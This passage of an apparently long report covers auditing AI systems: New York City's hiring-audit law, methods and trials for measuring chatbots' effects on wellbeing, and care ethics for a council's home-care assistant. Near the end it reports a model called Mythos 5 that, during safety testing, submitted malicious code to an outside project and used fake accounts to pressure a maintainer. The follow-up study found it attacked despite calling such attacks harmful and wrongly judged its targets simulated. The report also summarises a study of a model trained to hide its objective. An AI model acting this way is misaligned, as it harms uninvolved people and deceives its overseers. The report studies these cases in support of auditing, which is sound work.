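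An employer can save money by keeping a bad audit private. Fines for a year of daily violations would total at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case. The city's rules therefore gave employers with the worst results the most reason not to publish them.

### What auditors said in interviews

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts working with the law between July and December 2023. The interviewees described practices that nobody could have detected from a table of impact ratios.

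One client had no record of applicants' sex, so it assumed that half were men and half were women, as in the national population. Some auditors guessed race and sex from names, which the city forbids. Other clients had never collected data on race or sex and argued that their software therefore couldn't be biased. Several early audits were done by another department of the same company, on the theory that it counted as independent, although the city's rule excludes the employer's own employees.

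Another weak point was that the guidance says little about how to choose the data. An auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", one interviewee said, though this auditor and others said they would never do so. Auditors also had trouble getting data, because the employer is responsible for having the audit done but the data often belong to the vendor. Vendors cited trade secrets, and non-disclosure agreements also hindered access. One auditor described having to be "aggressive" to get the necessary data.

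These accounts come from 16 people, some of whom had businesses to promote, so they can't show how common each practice was. But even one admitted case gives anyone checking an audit a reason to ask where the figures for men and women came from, because an invented 50/50 split looks exactly like a real one in a published table. Gerchick's team likewise learned about the random scores by reading how the auditors described their data.

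The interviews also showed benefits that the ratios don't measure. Some companies wrote down for the first time what their software did, and staff outside the technical teams began to feel they could have an opinion about it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for its New York jobs. One of Groves's interviewees compared the law to a first pancake, which usually comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

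### Enforcement

The city relies largely on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

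The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt both work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law. One company may account for several of the potential violations, but the gap between one and 17 still suggests that the department had hardly read the audits critically. It had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help.

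The choice of companies weakened the review. All 32 came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review could not identify employers that had not published an audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints and more thorough reviews, including interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law, because in one test call the hotline told the caller to take the complaint to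 the accused employer.

DLA Piper expects tougher enforcement and has advised employers not to assume that their existing audits comply. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also goes beyond ratios by requiring a study and a public report on how such software affects employees.

### What a stricter rule could fix

The law, rather than the impact ratio, caused much of what went wrong in New York. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. That would remove most of the uncertainty about who needs an audit. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before using the software, and that the city keep every version public. If an employer withheld an audit because it disliked the result but used the software anyway, the register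 would then have an obvious gap. The city could also forbid random scores, require ratios at the cut-off each employer uses, and make auditors publish bounds for missing data.

Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even though any figure would be arbitrary. A minimum would at least stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.33 and continuing to use the tool. But on its own it could make matters worse, because an auditor who can choose the rows would have a stronger reason to choose flattering ones. The rule would also have to specify how to treat a published ratio of 0.8 with bounds from 0.53 to 1.2. It therefore makes sense to fix the register and the data before setting a minimum.

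Requiring employers to register their audits, with a fine large enough to deter violations, would get the results published and still let rejected applicants use them in lawsuits. Barring the use of audits against employers in court could also encourage honest publication, but it would remove one of the few uses a rejected applicant has for an audit.

Even the strictest rule would leave other problems. Applicants can decline to state their race, and they may have good reasons. The law could add age and disability to its categories, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, but a single ratio for all disabled people could hide a penalty for applicants who stammer. There may be too few of them to calculate a separate ratio. To detect that penalty, the auditor would have to test the software with recordings of people who stammer and ask them about the interview.

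An impact ratio also doesn't measure how well the software chooses people. A comment on the draft rule, published in the department's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, objected that bias cannot be "boiled down to a simple impact ratio" and said that an audit must consider whether the scores are valid. Even random selection could meet a minimum ratio, so checking validity requires comparing the scores with how well people do the job.

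Finally, the impact ratio covers only the software's part in the decision. A manager who interviews the applicants it selects may reject most of the women, and no law requires the employer to publish the manager's impact ratio. Wright and colleagues point out that an applicant who reads a worrying audit and asks for a human reviewer instead cannot know whether the human is worse.

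## Measuring effects on users' wellbeing

A chat assistant could treat every group of users alike and still leave them all lonelier, which an impact ratio would not reveal. An auditor therefore has to measure users' wellbeing directly. Methods include scoring a chatbot's replies to imaginary users and following real users for a year. Randomised trials give the best evidence that a chatbot caused a change. Those published so far have mostly found small average effects, which can conceal serious harm to a few people.

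### Three ideas of wellbeing

Suppose an 83-year-old client enjoys talking to the assistant so much that she stops inviting her friends, who used to visit twice a week and now come once a month. Whether she is better off depends on what wellbeing is.

If wellbeing consists of pleasant feelings outweighing unpleasant ones, an AI assistant has done a user good as long as she is more cheerful than before. If it consists of satisfaction with one's life as a whole, the effect depends on how she judges her life. She might enjoy each day and still be disappointed by how few people she saw that year. She might also be satisfied only because she has stopped expecting visitors. Other philosophers hold that certain things, such as friendship and health, make a life go better whether or not the person enjoys them. On that view, if she has fewer visits because of the assistant, the loss counts against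 it even if she is cheerful and satisfied.

Psychologists have questionnaires for all three.

| Questionnaire | What people report | Idea of wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | How often they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in the past two weeks | Feeling |
| Scale of Positive and Negative Experience | How often they have pleasant and unpleasant feelings | Feeling |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they feel left out or lack companionship | Feeling, about relationships only |
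| Satisfaction with Life Scale | How far they agree with five statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" | Satisfaction |
| Lubben Social Network Scale | How many relatives and friends they see and could ask for help | Having what makes a life go well |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving | Their relationships, sense of purpose, skills and feelings | All three |

Researchers have checked the reliability and validity of these scales, but validated scales can still give different results for the same people. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with gratitude writing, participants' life satisfaction rose by 1.44 points on a scale from 5 to 35, but their balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings did not change significantly. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app for students, the app improved positive feelings but had no detectable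 effect on negative ones. The council should therefore choose its scale before it sees any results. For an assistant that might replace visitors, it should also measure users' contact with other people.

### Scoring simulated conversations

The cheapest method is to write messages that a distressed user might send, give them to the chatbot and score the replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes such a test of an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The test included more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. An automated grader judged 97% of the updated model's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians also found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model.

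Developers can repeat these tests after every update and include situations too dangerous to try on real people. But OpenAI defined what counts as an acceptable reply, so a score of 97% shows that the model follows OpenAI's rules closely. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another about the right reply only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also chose the conversations for their difficulty, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

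The council's auditor could use this method to check whether the assistant asks a follow-up question when a client writes "mustn't grumble" after a bad night. The method can't show whether the question helps, because no real client takes part in the test.

### Reading real conversations

A chatbot's behaviour can also change over weeks of use, which a test with single messages would miss. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) reports an audit of about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1 and two companion chatbots, Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted the users' messages into five categories, such as distress or a request for help, and the replies into seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

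GPT-4.1 tended to give distressed users advice, Replika asked them questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from 110 people who talked to it weekly for four weeks. When they expressed distress that came from within rather than from an outside event, the probability that GPT-4.1 asked a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week. It increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere. The mix of user messages stayed about the same, so it doesn't explain the change.

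Chu and colleagues measured replies but not what happened to users afterwards, so they can't tell whether fewer questions did any harm. They consider follow-up questions helpful because these keep people working through a problem. But one man interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) had been frustrated by a therapist who kept giving advice and asking whether he had tried it, and he preferred AI companions that simply listened. The comparison between chatbots is weaker than the finding about GPT-4.1, because users chose which Character.AI and Replika conversations to donate.

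Conversations can also contain signs of how users are doing. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) defines 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, which it describes as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces a person's autonomy. Annotators looked for these behaviours in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and signs of harm linked to the chatbot appeared in 10.5%.

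The 63.2% is not a rate of dependence, because more than half of the instances consisted of users sharing details of their private lives or treating the chatbot as a real companion, which many people do without ill effect. Five conversations accounted for 60.7% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the behaviours automatically. For 12 of the 14, at least one model met their standard. The test sets had one message showing the behaviour for every four that didn't, but such messages are usually much rarer. If a detector caught 90% of the messages that show emotional dependence and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, 82% of its flags would be correct in the test sets. But annotators found emotional dependence in only 178 of the 12,726 user messages, about 1.4%. At that rate, only about 20% of the flags would be correct,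 so someone would have to read the flagged messages before acting on them.

The models never detected the two rarest behaviours: users returning compulsively to the chatbot, and users telling it that they no longer need to talk to other people. The second would be the most useful sign for the client whose friends have stopped coming, but she may never mention it to the assistant.

### How many users to check for a rare harm

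OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, about one four-hundredth of Nguyen and colleagues' 63.2%. OpenAI's figure is so much lower because it was looking for more worrying signs and included everyone who uses a general-purpose chatbot. The council could not use either figure to predict attachment among its own clients.

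A rate of 0.15% is also hard to detect. If an auditor picks users at random, the chance that one user shows no signs is 0.9985, and the chance that n users all show none is 0.9985ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this must fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9985) ≈ 2,000

The council has only 1,200 clients. If the same rate applied to them, an auditor who checked every one would still have a 17% chance of finding no cases, so a clean result would be poor evidence that the assistant is safe in this respect. Estimating the rate to within a third of its value would take about 23,000 people, so around 20 councils of this size would have to pool their results. Both calculations assume that the auditor recognises every case, and the detection results give reason to doubt this.

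### Surveys and the direction of cause

Surveys can reach many people and cover parts of their lives that they never mention to a chatbot. In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

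AI friends may have made these young people lonelier, or lonely people may be more likely to look for an AI friend. Moving to a new town could also lead to both loneliness and the use of an AI friend. Even if AI friends have no effect on loneliness, lonely people's greater interest in them could easily produce such a result. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely. If half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others take up an AI friend, 150 users would be lonely and 175 wouldn't. About 46% of users would then be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users.

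More encouraging results have the same problem. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. These people are much more like the council's clients than Gallup's teenagers are. But the frequent users may also have been healthier or more sociable, which could explain the improvement.

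### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who uses a chatbot or which version each person gets. With enough people, the groups should start out alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest such trials, by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers acknowledge that the chatbot might not have caused the fall, because every group used one.

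People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reported that the people with the worst outcomes were "simply those who used ChatGPT the most". Like Gallup's, this finding is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk and a bad week could make someone both lonelier and more talkative.

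The results for voice need similar care. Voice users were less lonely than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent, but the voice versions had led people to spend longer in conversation, at 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can reintroduce the kind of bias that randomisation is meant to prevent.

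*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial with better comparison groups. For two weeks, 296 first-year students texted a supportive chatbot, texted a fellow student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had briefly met in person first, which may have helped. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the chatbot. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, thinks AI companions might still help more isolated people, such as the elderly.

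In November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial that reversed the usual design by taking AI away. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked access to more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group also saw more people in person. The trial found no significant effect on general wellbeing or on time spent working. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends and colleagues for help instead.

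Two weeks after the trial, the group that had given up AI for 14 days was still less lonely, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI may have expected to feel more sociable.

### How many people a trial needs

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small. Loneliness scores in the OpenAI and MIT trial had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4, so an effect of this size would be about 0.08 points. Changing one answer out of eight by one step would shift the score by more than that.

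The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)²/d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. When d is 0.1, each group needs about 1,570 people, or 3,140 in total.

Zhao and colleagues needed far fewer participants because they questioned the same people repeatedly. Comparing people with their own starting scores removes much of the variation between them. If the before and after scores correlate at 0.8, the number needed falls by 64%, to about 565 per group. The council could barely reach that number by giving the assistant to 600 clients and making the other 600 wait, provided almost nobody dropped out.

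An audit may not need to detect so small an effect. In the home-care example, the system fails the wellbeing criterion if loneliness rises by one point more among users than among people still waiting for it, on a ten-point scale. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, that difference is 0.4 standard deviations, and about 100 people per group would be enough to detect it, even without using their starting scores. A council that wanted to rule out smaller harms would have to pay for a larger trial.

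### Following users for a year

A study lasting a few weeks may be too short to show friendships fading. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about 12 months later, using the thriving inventory. People heavily involved with chatbots at the start tended to remain so. Those more involved at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

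The statistical links between early chatbot use and later wellbeing were only about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Nobody assigned these users to Character.AI at random, and the 63% who didn't answer the second survey may have fared quite differently. The researchers measured time with other people at the same point as final wellbeing, so unhappiness could have led people to withdraw, rather than withdrawal making them unhappy. A year-long study can show whether a pattern lasts, but it still needs a comparison group to show what caused it. The council could run a year-long study with a comparison group by keeping half its clients on the waiting list, if it were willing to delay the service that long.

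### What an average hides

Suppose an assistant makes 950 of 1,000 users better off by 0.05 standard deviations and the other 50 worse off by a whole standard deviation. The average change is almost zero, so an auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that the assistant had no effect.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder, in five steps. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social ties. The estimates were precise enough to make an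 average effect much above 0.1 standard deviations unlikely.

Individual patterns varied more. Over the month, about 23% of participants became sadder about ending their conversations while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. Some people showed this pattern with the cold versions too, so warmth can't account for every case. The researchers estimate that warmth produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed to it, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics. These are signs of attachment, not diagnoses, but an auditor who looked only at average health scores would have missed them.

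An audit report should give the share of users in each group whose scores got much worse, using a cut-off chosen in advance. Detecting a difference between groups takes a large sample. If 10% of users would get much worse without the assistant and 15% with it, a trial needs about 690 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Deciding beforehand who is most at risk also helps. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that heavy, emotionally dependent use can worsen loneliness, particularly among people with little human support. For the council, those people would be the clients who live alone and have no regular visitors.

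### Satisfaction and time spent

Companies often already have satisfaction ratings and usage figures, but these are risky proxies for wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the warmer versions of the chatbot 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, although these versions were no more helpful and no better for anyone's health. The advantage was also mostly due to novelty. It shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to four in the twentieth, so a company that asked for ratings on the first day would have overestimated how much people would like the chatbot later.

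Users may also be unable to notice a feature that protects them. OpenAI tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the feature's benefit.

The time a client spends with an AI assistant is an ambiguous measure of her wellbeing. She might talk to it for an hour because she enjoys it, or because she has chest pain and it keeps misunderstanding her. She might stop using it because it upsets her, or because her friends have started visiting again. Long daily use isn't a dependable warning sign. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from giving it up, though people who had held an account for longer did.

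### What the law requires companies to assess

Laws on companion chatbots focus on emergencies and minors. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. It applies to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It might well cover a New York version of the council's assistant.

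California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. The referral count will be hard to interpret, since it could rise because more users are in danger or because the software gets better at detecting them. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for regular outside audits.

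In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The orders sought information and did not create a continuing duty to assess anything.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks every year, including risks to minors and to users' wellbeing. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to public health. The EU's code of practice for these developers singles out four such risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code doesn't name widespread loneliness, though a developer could decide that it is a systemic risk too.

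None of these provisions requires a wellbeing scale, a comparison group or a follow-up period. A company could comply with all of them without finding out whether its ordinary users are better or worse off. The council would have to write such a requirement into its own contract with the supplier.

### Where interviews and clinicians are needed

Many wellbeing studies include short questionnaires about symptoms of depression and anxiety, such as the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. A high score is a reason for a clinician to see the person, not a diagnosis. An 83-year-old who reports tiredness and bad sleep may be depressed, or hip pain may be keeping her awake. One of the nine PHQ-9 questions is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so the auditor needs someone qualified to respond the same day to anyone who reports them. Anyone who reads clients' conversations needs the same arrangement in place before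 starting.

Audits also need clinicians to judge unusual cases, such as a widow who talks to the assistant as if it were her husband. This might be a harmless comfort, a part of grieving or an early sign of dementia. A detector trained to find emotional attachment would probably flag the conversation in all three cases.

Interviews are the best way to find out why a score changed. When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a mixed or negative change. The answers also suggested reasons that can't be found in a loneliness score, such as having fewer distractions or turning to a colleague with a question.

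If a council's client has fewer visitors since its new AI assistant began checking on her every morning, the auditor should ask her about it and, with her permission, ask her friends. They may have stopped coming because one of them can no longer drive, or because they heard about the assistant and thought she no longer needed them. A survey of the assistant's users wouldn't reach these friends, because they don't use it.

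## Assessing whether people are cared for

A client can do well while nobody is looking after her. Suppose one client is fit and cheerful and has plenty of friends, but the council has lost her file and would not find out if she fell. Another is in the last weeks of her life and often in pain, and her son and a nurse attend to everything that can be relieved. The first client would score higher on a wellbeing scale, but only the second is being cared for.

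Care also differs from a warm tone. If a client tells the chat assistant that she fell in the night, it can reply within a second that it is sorry, but she has not been cared for if nobody then rings or visits.

### Tronto's five phases

Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher defined care in 1990 as everything people do "to maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. This covers brain surgery and the laundry, so it is too broad to audit. Their account of how care proceeds is more useful. Tronto (2016), in *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, describes four phases and the quality that each one develops in people who practise it:

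- Caring about means noticing that someone has a need, which takes attentiveness.
- Caring for means accepting that one has to do something about it, which takes responsibility.
- Caregiving is the work itself, which takes competence.
- Care-receiving is the response of the person helped, and it calls for responsiveness, because the response often reveals a new need.

In *Democratic Caring and Global Responsibilities for Care*, Tronto (2013) adds a phase she calls "caring with". It begins when people have seen the cycle repeat often enough to expect others to keep taking part, and it depends on trust and solidarity.

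On this account, care is something people do, more than an attitude they have. *The Political Dimension of Care. An Interview with Joan Tronto* (Casalini and Re, 2024) stresses this and points out that the phases of care often fall to people at different levels of a hierarchy, who may disagree about what the recipient needs. This is true of the home-care system, where the assistant flags a worrying reply, a duty officer decides what to do, a carer does it and the client lives with the result. The client can still go without help when everyone does their own part properly, so an auditor has to check each phase separately.

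### Evidence for each phase

The assistant's logs show which needs came to light, but a missed need is one that nobody logged. The auditor can estimate how many there were by comparing two sets of records. Suppose that over one winter clients reported 40 falls to the assistant, while carers wrote down 30 falls in their own notes, and 12 falls appear in both. The assistant therefore picked up 12 of the 30 falls that the carers knew about, or 40%. If it picked up the same share of all falls, the total was

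40 × 30/12 = 100

The two sources together contain 58 different falls out of an estimated 100, so about 42 went unrecorded. This method, which ecologists also use to count animals, assumes that the two sources are independent. That is doubtful here, because a client who hides a fall from the assistant will probably hide it from her carer too. If so, there were more than 100 falls.

The best evidence of responsibility is in documents such as contracts, rotas and written procedures. The supplier's contract might require it to forward worrying replies within five minutes, and the council's procedure might require the duty officer to review them, but neither might require anyone to visit. An auditor could pick ten worrying replies, including some from a Sunday and a bank holiday, and try to name the person who had to act on each. If nobody had to act on a reply, the council fails on responsibility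 even if a neighbour happened to help.

Assessing competence requires an expert reviewer who knows the local circumstances. In Accelerating AI Ethics' *6-Pack of Care* (2025), an Oxford podcast, the social-care researcher Caroline Green describes a person who fell at home. A supporter asked an AI system how to help the person up, and it recommended calling an ambulance. The supporter called, but no ambulance was available. A nurse who knew how long ambulances take in that town in January might reject the system's advice, even though it might seem sound from the transcript alone.

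The reviewer also has to know what resources the carer had. Tronto observes that the people responsible for care may give it too few resources and leave caregivers to cope. If the council allows a carer 15 minutes to wash and dress a woman who needs 40, a reviewer who sees a rough, hurried wash may blame the carer for the council's decision.

Caring together can be assessed only over time. One sign of trust is that clients keep reporting their problems. The auditor could use carers' notes or hospital records to find clients who reported a fall and later had another. If most of those who got help after the first fall reported the second, but most of those who got no help did not, the council has discouraged some of its clients from reporting problems.

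Tronto also wants everyone involved to have a voice in who does which caring work. Green reports a fear among people in social care that carers will visit once a day instead of twice because an AI system is there. Minutes and budgets would show whether the council cut visits in this way, and whether it asked clients, families and carers first.

### What only the recipient can show

That leaves the fourth phase, how the client receives the help. Suppose a carer arrives on time, feeds a client a nutritious hot lunch and accurately writes "ate well" in the notes. But the client can feed herself slowly with a spoon, and she wanted to. Tronto uses much the same example in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), where she argues that only the recipient's response can show whether care has met the need.

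The argument depends on what a need is. The client needed enough calories, but she also needed to eat in a way she could bear. Other people can check the calories, but what she can bear is a fact about her. The carer's notes describe what the carer did, and an expert can judge whether it was safe and skilful. Neither can establish that the client was not humiliated, so verifying the fourth phase requires evidence from her. Casalini and Re see this phase as a guard against paternalism, since otherwise the people giving help would also decide whether it had worked.

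A person's account of her own care may be wrong or incomplete. She may praise a carer who missed an infected sore, or say that everything is fine because she fears losing her care hours. The auditor needs both her account and an expert's review, and can't substitute a satisfaction rating for either.

Clients with advanced dementia are the hardest case for this argument because they may be unable to give any account of their care. Tronto writes that a baby or a patient in a coma will not say that the help worked, but that care is still incomplete until the need is met. In her view, finding out whether it has been met means looking at the situation again.

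Suppose carers wash a client with advanced dementia every morning. She can't say whether this suits her, but she may stiffen when she hears the tap, push the flannel away or hum to herself. If she fights a carer who hurries and relaxes with one who warms the towel first, her reactions are some evidence of how she experiences their care. Her daughter might add that her mother has always hated having wet hair. If the client fights every carer every morning, the auditor can't tell whether she objects to the washing, has a painful shoulder or is frightened by something else.

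Assessors can learn even less from a client in a coma. Nurses can check whether her skin is unbroken and her mouth is moist, which shows whether carers have met some of her bodily needs. Only her past wishes, or people who knew her, could suggest whether she would have minded a stranger washing her.

A weaker version of the argument is therefore still correct. An auditor can do without the recipient's testimony, but somebody has to observe the recipient. The chat assistant can't do this because it collects only typed replies. The logs for a client with advanced dementia may contain nothing but unanswered messages, so the auditor needs someone to observe her in person.

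### Ratings of empathy

Several studies have found that people rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones. In the best known, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) took 195 health questions that volunteer doctors had answered on a Reddit forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals compared the answers without being told which were which. They rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211, so part of the gap may reflect how much time the doctors had. The people who asked the questions did not rate the answers.

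*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read descriptions of other people's experiences and rated replies to them. They rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, even when trained crisis-line workers wrote the human replies and even when the raters knew which replies came from AI.

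In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked participants to describe a difficult situation, then sent them a reply written by either an AI system or another person. Some replies were labelled with the wrong source. Participants felt more heard after reading the AI system's replies than the human ones, but they felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI-written.

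*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect of labels in nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive. Those who suspected that the human had used AI thought less of the replies.

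The label can reasonably change how a reader responds to the same words, because a message from a person also shows that somebody knows about the trouble and has spent time on it. If the duty officer writes "that sounds painful", the client learns that somebody at the council knows about her hip. She learns much less when the assistant writes it, unless she has reason to think that the assistant passes her messages on.

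All four studies measured how people perceived a piece of text. None checked whether anyone's need was met, so they are evidence about tone and, in the last two, about one small part of receiving care. An auditor who wants to know how the assistant's messages affect clients should also test them with a label saying that software wrote them. A council could make its clients feel more heard by putting a human name on the messages, but that would deceive them.

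Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and Green's guest on the podcast, also warns that counting a chatbot's words of support, or asking people whether they feel better afterwards, can't distinguish care from flattery and dependence. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports this, since users found warmer chatbots more engaging but no more helpful.

### Conduct and motive

Caring conduct and caring motives don't always occur together. A carer who can't stand a client may still wash her gently and on time, and one who adores her may give her the wrong tablets. Tronto's phases mostly describe conduct, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, care ethics as a whole also gives moral importance to caring motivation and emotion.

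The council's criteria should mostly concern conduct, because conduct directly affects the client and an auditor can find evidence of it. Motive still matters because it helps predict what a carer will do in situations that no rule covers. If the boiler breaks, for example, a carer who wants the client to be all right will probably do something sensible.

What people say about their values is a poor guide to whether they will help others. *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) shows this in an experiment in which theology students walked past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those who were late. Whether they were on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. An auditor could therefore learn more about a home-care agency from how much time its rota leaves between visits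 than from its mission statement.

The same gap exists in AI models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 model on cybersecurity tasks. The model submitted malicious code to a software project run by people uninvolved in the test, and it created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

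*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 was a particularly clear case.

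The study shows that an auditor can't infer what a model will do from what it calls harmful. But a cyberattack is very different from a morning message to a pensioner, and the study can't show how often a care assistant would ignore its stated values. If the council's assistant says it would never ignore a fall, the auditor has learned almost nothing. The auditor would learn far more by sending it 200 realistic messages, some of which mention a fall in passing. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. If the assistant ignores a fall in a test, the supplier shouldn't be able to excuse this on the grounds that the fall was fictional.

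Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, may eventually help auditors learn more about why a model acts as it does. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an aim that it would not admit to, and challenged four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send it questions failed. Reading the training data also helped, so the teams' success was not due to interpretability alone. Such methods might one day show that the assistant asks about a client's hip mainly to keep her talking, but they would not show that it feels any concern for her. Few councils could arrange the access or expertise needed to use them.

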